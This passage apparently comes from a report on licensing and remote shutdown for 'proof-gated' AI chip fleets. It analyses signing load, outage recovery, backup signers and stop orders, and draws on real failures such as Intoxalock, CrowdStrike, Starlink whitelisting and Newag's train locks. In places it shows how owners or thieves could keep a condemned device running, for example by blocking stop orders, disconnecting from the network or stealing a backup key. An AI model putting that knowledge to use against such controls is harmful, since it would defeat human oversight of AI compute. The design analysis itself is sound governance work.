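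Four times a year, the nonprofit ICANN brings trusted volunteers to a secure site to use the master key for the root, the top level of the internet's name system. They normally produce three months of signatures, which the company Verisign needs for its daily signing of the root. In April 2020, pandemic travel bans threatened the next meeting, and ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could attend (Murphy 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, seven people went to the site, the volunteers took part by video, and they deliberately stockpiled nine months of signatures at once.

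Kolkman, who has taken part in these ceremonies, explained in TechTarget's *COVID-19 strains critical certificate authority processes* that signing further ahead leaves a stolen key usable for longer. With quarterly signing, a stolen daily signing key stays usable for at most about 90 days.

ICANN controlled much of this risk by holding the extra signatures and sending them to Verisign one quarter at a time, on roughly the usual schedule, as its notice *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign* shows. If a daily key had leaked, ICANN could in principle have withheld the sets it hadn't yet sent.

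A fleet's authority could do the same. Its signers could prepare several months of licenses, and a separate office could lock them away and release each one when it fell due. The fleet would then keep running if the signers fell ill or couldn't agree to meet, and a condemned device would still get no new license after its current one expired. The office would need strong locks, because a thief who took the licenses could keep condemned devices running for months. The method also wouldn't help if the office failed, and it can't work with Petrie's main hardware design because nobody can sign licenses for it in advance.

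### Signing load and the backlog after an outage

More frequent renewal requires more signatures. When Let's Encrypt announced its six-day certificates, it expected that it might have to issue 20 times as many certificates as before, according to Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let’s Encrypt* (2024). Renewing every three days instead of every 60 would produce exactly that increase.

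Petrie's hardware design multiplies the load again, because every block on a chip needs its own licenses. At the rate worked out earlier for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, about 23,000 signatures a second, the authority would sign 3.65 trillion licenses in five years. (Petrie's footnote gives 36 trillion, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument there.)

During an outage, the backlog of license renewals grows until every block is waiting. It then stops growing, because each block needs only one current license, however many renewals it missed. If blocks renew every 12 hours, the backlog reaches its maximum of a billion signatures after 12 hours. After service resumes, an authority that can sign only at the average rate takes 12 hours to clear that backlog, and one with four times that capacity takes three hours.

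Shorter outages also leave a long queue, because routine requests keep arriving while the authority works through the old ones. If its capacity is c times the average load, the authority takes D/(c − 1) to catch up after an outage of length D, as long as it finishes before the first devices it served need another license. With capacity 25% above the average load, a two-hour outage takes eight hours to clear. For each device, the outage lasts until its own license arrives, so the D in the formula has to include its time in the queue.

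The order in which the authority renews licenses after an outage affects how many devices stop. Suppose licenses last three days, chips renew every 12 hours, and the authority returns after an outage of two and three-quarter days, with half the fleet stopped and no spare signing capacity. If it renews the stopped chips first, restarting them takes six hours, and by then the licenses of all the running chips have expired and they have stopped too. If it renews the running chips first, starting with those closest to expiry, none of them stops, and the others restart over the following six hours. The fleet loses the same total working time either way, but in the second case half of its owners see no interruption.

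A badly designed renewal system can also fail to catch up at all. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage in Amazon's cloud. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and checks in with it every few minutes. These checks depended on a database that became unreachable for just over two and a half hours, and the leases gradually timed out.

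When the database came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. Restoring all the leases took about three hours after the database recovered, longer than the original failure had lasted.

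Customers' programs already running on those servers continued throughout, because a server without a lease lost only the ability to accept new programs. A proof-gated device could follow a similar rule: an expired license would block new programs but let approved ones continue. That would protect a factory or a hospital much better than a complete stop, but it would do little about a condemned chip already running the dangerous program.

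Petrie proposes preparing for a broken connection by making licenses last for days and arranging another way to carry the data, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. A chip has to send only about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request its licenses, so all the requests from a site with 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte, which a courier could carry on a memory stick.

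Gray and Cheriton found a more efficient way to renew leases on files that every workstation used, such as standard programs. The server periodically broadcast one message that extended all of those leases, and when someone wanted to change a file, the server left it out of the next broadcast. An authority could likewise sign one dated message a day that renewed every license in the fleet except those on an attached list. Anyone could copy and pass on the message, so it would be hard to block and quick to distribute after an outage. But each device would need a trustworthy clock, and the method wouldn't work for Petrie's blocks, which need individual licenses.

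### Treating an outage differently from a refusal

An authority can escape the trade-off only if devices can tell an outage from a withdrawn permission by something other than the authority's silence. One way is to combine a long license with a stop order or a revocation list. A device may then run until its license expires unless it receives a signed order to stop immediately. With 90-day licenses renewed weekly, the fleet could keep running through an 83-day outage, and a device that received a stop order would halt within minutes.

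Gray and Cheriton's server first asked each workstation to approve a change, and waited for a lease to run out only when a workstation didn't answer. However, their workstations had no reason to ignore the request. An owner who blocks the stop order for an AI chip can keep the chip running until its license expires, up to 90 days later. Let's Encrypt had so little confidence in revocation that it planned to omit the web addresses for checking revocation from its six-day certificates (*We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*). A stop order shortens the delay only if the owner cooperates, so the license length still has to be acceptable for owners who don't.

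The authority could also appoint a backup signer that can only extend licenses. The backup signer's staff can get information that the device can't, by telephoning the authority or checking the latest list of condemned devices.

The protocol that leases addresses to devices on a network has a similar arrangement. Two servers share the work and exchange records of the leases they have granted. *DHCPv6 Failover Protocol* (Mrugalski and Kinnear, 2017) sets out what happens when they lose contact. Either server may keep extending existing leases, but it must not give out an address from the other server's share once the lease on that address has run out. Each extension may run only a limited time past the expiry the other server has confirmed, or past the present if that expiry has already passed. In the paper's example, this limit is one hour, while a normal lease lasts three days. The number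 of extensions is not limited, so a device could renew every hour for as long as the servers remained cut off.

A fleet would also need a limit on the total time a backup signer could add to a license. Each device could hold two public keys, one for the authority and one for the backup signer. It would accept an extension from the backup signer only if its current license was still valid and its extensions added up to no more than a fixed maximum, E. A new license from the authority would reset the total to zero.

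With seven-day licenses, daily renewal and E = 14 days, the fleet can survive an outage of 20 days instead of six, provided that the backup signer starts work within the first six days. A condemned device still stops after six or seven days if the backup signer refuses to extend its license. Without a backup signer, the authority could get the same 20 days only by issuing 21-day licenses, and every condemned device would then keep running for 20 or 21 days.

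If somebody steals the backup key, a condemned device can run for up to 21 days, which is no longer than it could under the 21-day licenses. The thief can't restart a stopped device or license a new one. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, follows the same principle that stealing an easily attacked key should do as little damage as possible.

The backup signer would need to sign as fast as the authority, and would need separate servers, software and network connections so that a single fault didn't stop both. It would be little help after a power cut at a site that used Petrie's hardware blocks, because the blocks would have no valid licenses left to extend.

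## Outages that stopped working devices

In March 2026, a cyberattack on Intoxalock, an Iowa ignition interlock company, left drivers across the United States unable to start their cars. It is the closest real case to a proof-gated fleet losing its authority. Ignition interlocks are breath testers that keep an engine from starting if the driver has been drinking, and courts and state agencies impose them on people caught driving drunk. Intoxalock serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded*.

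An interlock can test a driver's breath without contacting a server. But the driver must visit a service center at set intervals to have the sensor recalibrated, and Intoxalock's calibration equipment needs the company's servers. If the driver misses the deadline, the car won't start, even if the driver is sober. The breath test resembles a proof check, which a device can do alone, while the calibration deadline works like a license's expiry date.

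### Eight days without calibrations

The attack came on Saturday 14 March. The log that Intoxalock (2026) kept on its status page gives the rest of the sequence:

- On 15 March, the company announced that it was investigating a "cybersecurity event" that affected its ability to serve customers.
- On 17 March, it told customers that their devices were operating and that they should go on using them as normal.
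- On 18 March, it let service centers give each device a 10-day extension and promised to pay for towing.
- On 22 March, at 5:30 in the afternoon, calibrations and installations resumed.

Intoxalock has explained little about the attack. It told Connecticut Public that it had paused some of its systems as a precaution (*CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company*, 2026). Security Boulevard cites a report by the security company UpGuard that an attacker had flooded the servers with traffic. If the pause was voluntary, Intoxalock faced a choice that any authority might face after a break-in. Disconnecting the servers keeps an intruder from misusing them, but the devices' permissions then start to expire.

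The message of 17 March was accurate for most customers. A driver who had calibrated on 10 March noticed nothing, but one who was due on 15 March couldn't start the car. Some states also require the device to lock after a failed breath test until a service center recalibrates it, as company spokesperson Rachael Larson explained in a statement to Landes in *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S.* Drivers who failed a test in those states could be stuck even if their next scheduled visit was weeks away. A proof-gated device that locks after a tampering alarm, and that only the authority can unlock, would have the same weakness.

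The extension worked much like a backup signer that can only prolong licenses. Intoxalock had to build it during the outage. Larson said the company wrote a new app and sent it to all its calibration devices while working out the terms with state regulators. This took four days. The app ran at the service centers, so a driver with a locked car first had to have it towed there.

Some states did not accept the arrangement. Landes listed Arkansas, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington as exceptions, but a notice on Intoxalock's status page named only Michigan and Washington. Drivers in states that did not accept it had to wait for full service to return. An authority whose fleet spans several jurisdictions could have the same problem if it hasn't agreed on emergency extensions in advance.

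A driver who got an extension on 18 March had until 28 March to return, six days after calibrations resumed. Tennessee instead gave Intoxalock customers a single deadline of 24 March, two days after the restart, and Intoxalock warned them that missing it could lengthen their time on the interlock program or make them start again. Because they shared a deadline, a second failure on 24 March would have affected all of them.

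### The sensors could have lasted longer

Breath sensors need calibration because they gradually lose accuracy, but the affected sensors could probably have gone much longer without it. *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, requires an interlock to stay accurate for at least 37 days without recalibration, enough for a 30-day service interval and a seven-day countdown to lockout. Manufacturers can ask for further tests at 67, 97 and 187 days, and their trade coalition told NHTSA that most devices could go two or three months between checks.

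States often set shorter intervals between visits because they also use the visits to supervise offenders. The technician downloads a record of every attempt to start the car, and a state may lengthen the interval as a reward for good behavior. A driver on a 30-day schedule who was a week late in March 2026 therefore probably had an accurate breathalyzer, but could not drive the car because a supervision deadline had passed.

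Interlock makers had already disagreed about whether drivers should be able to get around such lockouts with an emergency override, which lets them start the car without a breath test. NHTSA had asked for comments on a version that would work once per installation. Consumer Safety Technology, the company behind Intoxalock, opposed overrides because they "essentially allow a drunk driver one free pass to drive drunk". Its competitor LifeSafer objected to a proposal to block overrides on faulty devices, saying that a fault was "exactly when an override should be allowed". NHTSA left the decision to the states.

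Consumer Safety Technology's objection is strong against an override that skips the breath test, but much weaker against one that skips only the calibration date. Most of the drivers stranded in March could still have used their working devices to show that they were sober. An override limited to the missed appointment would still have required the breath test, as the 10-day extension did once it arrived.

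### How many drivers were stranded

Some reports greatly overstated the number of affected drivers. Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* (2026) reported that roughly 150,000 drivers couldn't start their vehicles, but that is Intoxalock's whole customer base. Larson said the affected drivers were "not the majority" and declined to give an exact number.

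The best figure covers only Connecticut. On 21 March, a week into the outage, Intoxalock told Connecticut Public that it had about 6,000 customers in the state and believed 7% to 10% of them would have needed a calibration since the disruption began. That is about 420 to 600 people.

The earlier formula, D/L, provides a check on this, assuming here that every driver waits until the last permitted day. If calibrations are 30 days apart (L), about 23% of drivers, or 1,400 people in Connecticut, should have one due during a seven-day outage (D). For the share to be only 7% to 10%, the average interval would have to be 70 to 100 days.

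Connecticut doesn't allow intervals that long. The state DMV's *Ignition Interlock Device Program* requires drivers to bring in their vehicles every 25 to 30 days or have their licenses suspended. Either the company's estimate was too low, or drivers don't wait until the last day.

The estimate may have come from a national average. Intoxalock's *Calibrations* gives intervals of 30 to 120 days, depending on the state. The New Jersey Administrative Code allows up to 67 days. *Ignition Interlock Model Legislation*, from AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, calls for a check every 60 days after the first month. The average across all of Intoxalock's customers could quite possibly be 70 days or more, but it would be the wrong number to use for Connecticut.

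Early visits could also explain the estimate. Suppose every Connecticut driver calibrates on day 25 and the device locks after day 30. Each driver then has at least five days left when the outage begins, and the share whose time runs out within seven days is (7 − 5)/25, or 8%. That is about 480 people, well within the company's range. In that case, calibrating five days early would have prevented about two-thirds of the expected lockouts. Intoxalock hasn't explained how it made the estimate, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

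Nationally, the formula gives only a wide range. If visits were due every 30 to 120 days, 7% to 27% of 150,000 drivers would have come due over the eight days, or 10,000 to 40,000 people. About half would have come due before 18 March, while no extension was available anywhere. Early visits would reduce these numbers, and lockouts after failed breath tests would add to them. The description "thousands" in Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) is therefore reasonable.

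Some of those drivers missed work. An auto shop in Maine told a local television station that cars that wouldn't start had filled its parking lot for at least a week. Intoxalock promised to cover costs that resulted directly from the pause.

### Cars that mistook a lost signal for theft

Intoxalock's customers could keep driving for days or weeks after the servers went down, but hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia lost the use of their cars almost immediately when the cars lost a satellite link in late November 2025. The cars had a factory-installed anti-theft module, the Vehicle Tracking System, which stays connected to a monitoring service. Because thieves may jam or disconnect the module, it treats a loss of contact as a sign of theft. According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the module responded to the lost reception by activating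 the immobilizer, which stops the engine from running.

Some Porsche engines in Russia wouldn't start, and others shut down soon after starting. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reported cases in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities, and a jump in service requests on Friday 28 November at Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group. The Moscow Times cited a Rolf representative as saying that the failure affected all models and engine types, but The Independent's *Hundreds of cars suddenly stop working across Russia* reported that it affected only cars built after 2013 that had the tracking system.

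Nobody has established why the link failed. Heise's *Porsche in Russia* reports that Porsche denied involvement and that Rolf thought the failure might have been deliberate. If Rolf was right, this was remote disablement rather than an outage, but the owners had no way to tell which it was from the module's behavior.

To get rid of the check, mechanics reset, disabled or removed the module, as ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) describes, and some owners got their cars going temporarily by rebooting the system themselves. Each car needed its own repair, so the disruption had no single end date like Intoxalock's, but the repairs didn't depend on anyone restoring the link.

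Owners of a proof-gated device wouldn't have this workaround, because the researchers who want such devices also want them to resist what the Russian mechanics did. A car alarm that reacts quickly to lost contact is tolerable because a garage can remove it. A sealed chip that reacted as quickly would stay off until contact with the authority returned, and anyone with a radio jammer could trigger the shutdown.

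### A certificate that ran out after ten years

On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts stopped accepting video from their owners' phones. A Chromecast is a small Google device that plays video from a phone or computer on a television. Before sending anything, the phone checks a chain of certificates to confirm that the Chromecast is genuine. An intermediate certificate in that chain, used for the whole product line, had expired after ten years, so phones reported working Chromecasts as untrusted devices. The failure also affected Chromecast Audio, a version for loudspeakers.

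The devices stopped working because a certificate with an expiry date set a decade earlier was not replaced in time. No server had crashed, and no attacker was involved. The certificate's long lifetime protected the fleet very well against short outages, but it also made the renewal easy to forget, since the people who set the date may have moved on long before it arrived. All the devices depended on this one certificate, so they failed together, and giving individual devices different expiry dates would not have helped.

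Google began sending out a software fix about four days later. It could do this because the Chromecasts could still connect to the internet and install updates. If the update system had also relied on the expired certificate, Google might have been unable to reach them.

Some owners had made the problem worse by restoring their Chromecasts to factory settings, a common response to a malfunction. A reset Chromecast has to go through setup again, and setup included the same failing check. Google advised other owners not to reset, and those who already had needed a further fix to the phone app. A fleet's authority would also need to tell owners quickly what not to do, particularly if restarting a device erases its remaining permission, as it would with Petrie's hardware off-switch.

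### A server that was slow to answer

A device's rule for what to do when an authority's server doesn't respond may not work when the server responds slowly. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, applications on Macs around the world took minutes to open or didn't open at all. When someone opens an application, the Mac may check with an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. This check lets Apple stop malicious software after people have installed it.

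Apple had designed the check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection skipped it and opened the application immediately. But that afternoon the server was reachable but overloaded, so Macs connected to it and waited. Owners found they could fix the problem by turning off their Wi-Fi. The problem lasted a few hours, until Apple fixed its servers, and the Macs needed no repair. Apple later promised stronger protection against server failures.

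The Mac lacked a short enough time limit, after which it would treat a slow answer as no answer. A limit is easy to add, but choosing its length involves a trade-off. A short limit lets somebody avoid the check on a device that fails open by slowing down the connection, and it lets ordinary congestion stop a device that fails closed. Renewing licenses well before they expire largely avoids the problem.

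### A policy that crashed its own checker

Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, had a failure on 12 June 2025 that came from the rules it applies to requests. Almost every request passes through a component called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its usage limits. Two weeks before the failure, engineers had added code for a new kind of limit. The code couldn't handle a policy with blank fields, but no policy had yet caused it to run, so the staged release didn't expose the fault.

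Someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the policy, and crashed again each time it restarted and reread it. Requests that needed its approval failed, which disrupted Google's own products and customers such as Spotify and Discord.

Google's engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within about 40. Most regions then recovered fairly quickly. In the large region based in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Amazon's engineers faced a similar overload four months later, when many servers tried to renew their leases at once.

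Google's outage is the one most like a bad specification in a proof-gated fleet. The checker and the policy each looked harmless, but together they brought the service down. Similarly, the fleet's authority could send every device a correctly signed specification that crashes the checker, and the devices would stop even though no one had refused them permission. Sealed devices would be harder to restore than Google's servers, which the company's engineers could reach and change in minutes.

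Google promised to spread policy data gradually, so that a bad entry would cause problems in one place first. It also promised to separate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open, so that a broken check would let requests through. Failing open is much harder to justify for a check that keeps a laboratory machine from making a virus than for a usage limit, where the worst result is usually that a customer gets some extra computing.

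### An update that did the damage

In the cases so far, devices stopped working because they didn't get a response they needed or because a check failed. In the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, the cause was a faulty file that reached devices exactly as CrowdStrike sent it. The company's security software runs deep inside Windows and regularly downloads files describing new kinds of attack. One of these files made the software read data that wasn't there, which crashed Windows.

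Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still widespread because many of those computers belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it, but most of those that had kept crashing and restarting before they could receive the correction. Someone usually had to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Roughly 99% of the computers were back online after about ten days.

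Computers that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes were unaffected. Being out of contact with the authority protected them, although it had harmed Intoxalock drivers and Porsche owners. Long licenses and backup signers would not have helped the 8.5 million affected computers, because no permissions had expired. It helps to send an update to a small part of the fleet first and to have devices return to the previous version if the new one fails. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files and gave customers more control over when to install them.

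Proof checking might have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, but only if the proof had shown that the program was safe with every data file it could ever receive, or if the devices had required a new proof with each file. CrowdStrike sent a new data file that day but did not change the program, so a device that checks each program only once, on arrival, would not have run a new check.

The six failures compare as follows:

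| Case | Cause | What the devices did | Who was affected | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intoxalock, March 2026 | Cyberattack, after which the company paused some systems | Kept working until a calibration was due, then blocked the car from starting | An estimated 420 to 600 people in Connecticut, probably thousands nationwide | 10-day extensions in most states after four days, full service after eight |
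| Porsche in Russia, November 2025 | Lost satellite link, for unknown reasons | Treated the silence as theft and shut off the engine | Hundreds of cars | Mechanics reset, disabled or removed the module, one car at a time |
| Chromecast, March 2025 | Certificate expired after ten years | Kept running, but phones refused to connect | Owners of second-generation and Audio models | Software update from about the fourth day, with a further fix for devices that owners had reset |
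| Apple, November 2020 | Overloaded server answered slowly | Waited for an answer before opening applications | Mac owners who were online | Apple fixed its servers within hours; going offline also worked |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields crashed the checker | Rejected requests that needed the checker | Google's cloud customers and their users worldwide | Engineers switched off the faulty code within about 40 minutes; the slowest region took up to two hours and 40 minutes |
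| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty file from a working authority | Crashed and restarted repeatedly | 8.5 million Windows computers | Mostly repairs by hand, about 99% complete after ten days |

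## Tractors, satellite terminals, inverters and trains

In 2022, Russian troops looted combine harvesters from a Ukrainian dealership and took them to Chechnya, where the machines would not start because someone had deliberately locked them remotely. Much of the press coverage was approving. A maker of solar inverters and a maker of trains have since been accused of disabling equipment whose owners had done nothing wrong. In 2026, Ukraine had SpaceX cut off every unregistered satellite terminal in the country.

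### The machines from Melitopol

Most of what is known about the theft comes from one CNN report, Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. It relied on a contact in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, who was not named for safety reasons. According to the contact, troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership. Over the next few weeks they took everything else, 27 machines worth nearly $5 million in all. Some went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The machines' GPS equipment showed their route as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt.

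Reporting outside CNN gives the story some support. The German broadcaster DW reported that Agrotek had posted on Facebook about thefts of John Deere harvesters and of machines from the Swedish maker Väderstad. Väderstad commented on the posts that the machines had a remote lock. It is less clear how many machines remote locking stopped. Reichenberger wrote in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* that it stopped some of the 27, and got no reply from the manufacturers before publication.

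CNN did not report who ordered the machines locked, and later accounts disagree. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealership, Agrotek. Telishevska's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* credited "the owners", and the Prindle Institute (2022), which studies ethics, credited John Deere. Agrotek presumably owned the unsold machines in its yard, so if it locked them, it disabled its own stolen property. If Deere locked them, it used a power that it keeps over machines it has already sold.

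Nobody cited a legal ground or warned the looters, and there are no reports that the lock stopped an innocent user. The lock held at least for a while. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* reported that some machines had been found abandoned at a farm near Grozny, and that the looters had found consultants to help bypass the lock. Even if the consultants failed, the looters could sell the machines for parts.

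### Doctorow's objection

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow was one of the few people who disliked the story, and in *20 May 2022* he admitted to being "a bit of a buzzkill" about it (Doctorow, 2022). The objection in Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* is that what John Deere did to the looters, "anyone can do to farmers, anywhere". Nobody fitted the lock specially for the war, and a farmer who bought a machine with the same lock depends on everyone who can send the disabling command not to misuse it. That could include the manufacturer, a government that orders the manufacturer to send it, and a thief with a dealer's password.

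Farmers already had reason to worry about Deere. Its software license did not let owners or independent mechanics modify the software on its machines, and several lawsuits accused the company of monopolizing repairs.

Defenders of the lock reply that it did what an owner would want. Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* described it as "finally" being "an ethical use of the Deere security system". Even Hackaday's *For once the long arm of John Deere presses the right button* (2022) agreed, on a site whose readers like to repair and modify their own equipment. Farm machinery is stolen all over the world, and DW noted that insurers recommend tracking devices.

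Stopping the harvesters in Melitopol was a good use of the lock, but Doctorow is concerned about how it will be used next, and one good use is little evidence about that. His objection counts against locks that a manufacturer controls much more than against locks in general. If only the owner had held the key, the harvesters would still have stopped, and Deere would have had no power over other farmers. But soldiers in an occupied city can force an owner to hand over a key, which they can't do to a company in Illinois.

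A proof-gated fleet can't let the owner be the only one with the key, because its authority needs to be able to stop owners who misuse their own devices.

### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, and a terminal is the dish that connects a user to it. By early 2026, Russian forces were mounting terminals on drones, which let operators steer the drones in real time over long distances. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* describes them as low-flying, hard to intercept and resistant to jamming.

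SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, so that a terminal on a fast-moving drone would lose its connection. On 2 February, Ukraine's Cabinet adopted a resolution creating a list of approved terminals, as RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reported. SpaceX began enforcing the list on 5 February, according to DroneXL (2026), and disconnected unlisted terminals throughout Ukraine, including the occupied territory.

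This was a refusal of service. Ukraine decided which terminals went on the list and SpaceX controlled the network, so either could stop a terminal from working.

A list of banned terminals would have disrupted far fewer people, but Ukraine would have had to identify the terminals that Russian forces held, which was harder than identifying its own. With a list of approved terminals, a mistaken omission cuts off a Ukrainian user instead of leaving an enemy terminal working, as it would with a list of banned ones.

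Terminal registration opened on 3 February and the first batch closed at 11:59 p.m. that day, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *How to register a terminal via “Diyu” or the Administrative Services Center* (2026), so civilians had very little time to join it. Soldiers registered through their units and DELTA, a military platform. Businesses were to use Diia, the government's online portal. Civilians had to go to a public service center with identity papers and every terminal they owned.

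Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*, a page of questions and answers from the first days, shows what happened to people who missed the first batch:

- Terminals submitted on 4 and 5 February stayed blocked until the ministry sent SpaceX the next batch, and owners had to allow up to 48 hours.
- The Diia section for businesses, which the ministry had promised for 3 February, was not yet available to everyone who needed it.
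- Queues formed at the service centers early in the morning, and most centers were on backup power because of Russian strikes on the electricity supply.
- Nobody could look up whether a particular terminal was on the list.

When asked how owners could appeal against a block, the ministry said only that these were "security-related matters" and that it would give details later. It confirmed that a blocked terminal would work again once its owner registered it. The ministry gave no figure for how many legitimate users lost service.

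The ministry said that even registered users' approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. A legitimate terminal on a fast train would therefore stop working, just as one on a drone would.

The measure seems to have disrupted Russian forces. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that they had lost communications and were attacking less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). DroneXL described a collapse of Russian command in several sectors. Ukraine had an interest in reporting success, but The Insider's *Russian war bloggers report Starlink outages after Kyiv announces “whitelists”* also found Russian complaints about lost connections.

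Allowing a month for registration before enforcement would have spared most legitimate users from disconnection. It would also have left Russian troops connected for another month, although the speed limit had already reduced the danger from drones. An authority replacing all the certificates in a proof-gated fleet would face the same choice, and in an emergency it would be under pressure to set the shorter deadline.

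### Deye's solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. The American company Sol-Ark sells Deye's hardware under its own brand, and the Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-rights site, describes an exclusive distribution agreement between the two companies. Owners had bought most of the disabled units from other sellers.

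Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company said an automatic authorization check had triggered a message on "a few" units without human involvement. Deye said the check was there for safety, because the units lacked the UL certification that American standards require and its contracts forbade distributors to sell them in the United States.

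EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor with an interest in embarrassing Deye, noted that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which protect a distributor's sales and have nothing to do with fire or electric shock. This suggests a possible commercial motive, which is compatible with a safety motive because an uncertified unit from an unofficial importer would violate both the certification requirement and the exclusivity agreement.

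Although the check was automatic, this was still remote disablement, because Deye decided which units would pass and the owners had no say when one failed. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If so, the inverters stopped when they received a refusal but kept running when they received no message, so an outage at Deye would not have stopped any of them. An owner could also have avoided the shutdown by disconnecting the inverter from the internet. Designers of AI chips prefer licenses that expire because they prevent this workaround.

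Deye's stated legal ground was its contracts with distributors, which the homeowners had never signed. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a discussion on an electricians' forum, an installer posting as solarken had heard that many buyers didn't know their unit was unauthorized. Other posts passed on secondhand reports that Sol-Ark's own units had stopped too, but Sol-Ark said that the affected inverters were not its products. BornCity included Britain and Pakistan among the affected countries, while Deye said that the problem was confined to the United States.

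Deye advised owners to contact it or their seller about getting regulatory approval. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions. It offered owners a discounted replacement until the end of the year, but a homeowner who accepted would have paid for a second inverter because of someone else's breach of contract.

The US Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national security risk. According to SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*, an inverter generally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and at least 65% of its component cost is domestic, rising to 75% in 2029. Because the rule sorts inverters by origin, an American inverter with the same authorization check would pass.

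### Trains that would not start after a repair

In 2021, the Polish operator Koleje Dolnośląskie (Lower Silesian Railways) invited bids to overhaul 11 Impuls trains. Their manufacturer, Newag, bid for the work, but an independent workshop, SPS, won the contract. SPS then couldn't get the overhauled trains to start. With more than half of the trains out of service, the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements, while SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day, according to RAILTARGET.

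SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the group found locks in the software of Impuls trains from several operators. Some trains would lock after standing still for more than 21 days. Others would lock if their GPS position fell within certain areas, which covered independent workshops. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy.

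Every year, a date-based lock stopped train 31WE-015 on 21 November, let it run again on 1 December, stopped it on 21 December and released it on 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to overhaul the train in November 2021. This pattern would result if the programmer meant the lock to apply from 21 November onward but had the code check separately whether the day was at least 21 and the month at least 11. If so, a mistake in the lock kept stopping the train years after the overhaul.

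These trains stopped under conditions someone had set in advance, without needing a remote order, so cutting their connections would not have helped. Dragon Sector unlocked most of them by changing stored settings. It didn't touch the program itself, because a new version would have needed full recertification before the trains could legally carry passengers. The lock on 31WE-015 was in the program, so a rule meant to keep unsafe software off the railway also kept that lock in place.

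Proof checking might not have caught it either. A train that won't start would satisfy a specification that only forbids dangerous actions, since a stationary train can't speed or pass a red signal. The specification would also have to require that a train in good condition starts when the driver operates the controls to start it.

Newag denies building in any locks. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna* (2025), it blames a workshop that took on the job without the necessary software license and then hired hackers. Newag argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns harm its reputation. But the same document records that Newag had bid for this contract and lost it, which weakens the argument.

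Newag's explanations also conflict. It had suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, but it states in its lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. The technical evidence strongly suggests that the locks were deliberate, but doesn't show who wrote them.

Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw in 2024 for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). Newag wants almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, in August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request for a closed trial.

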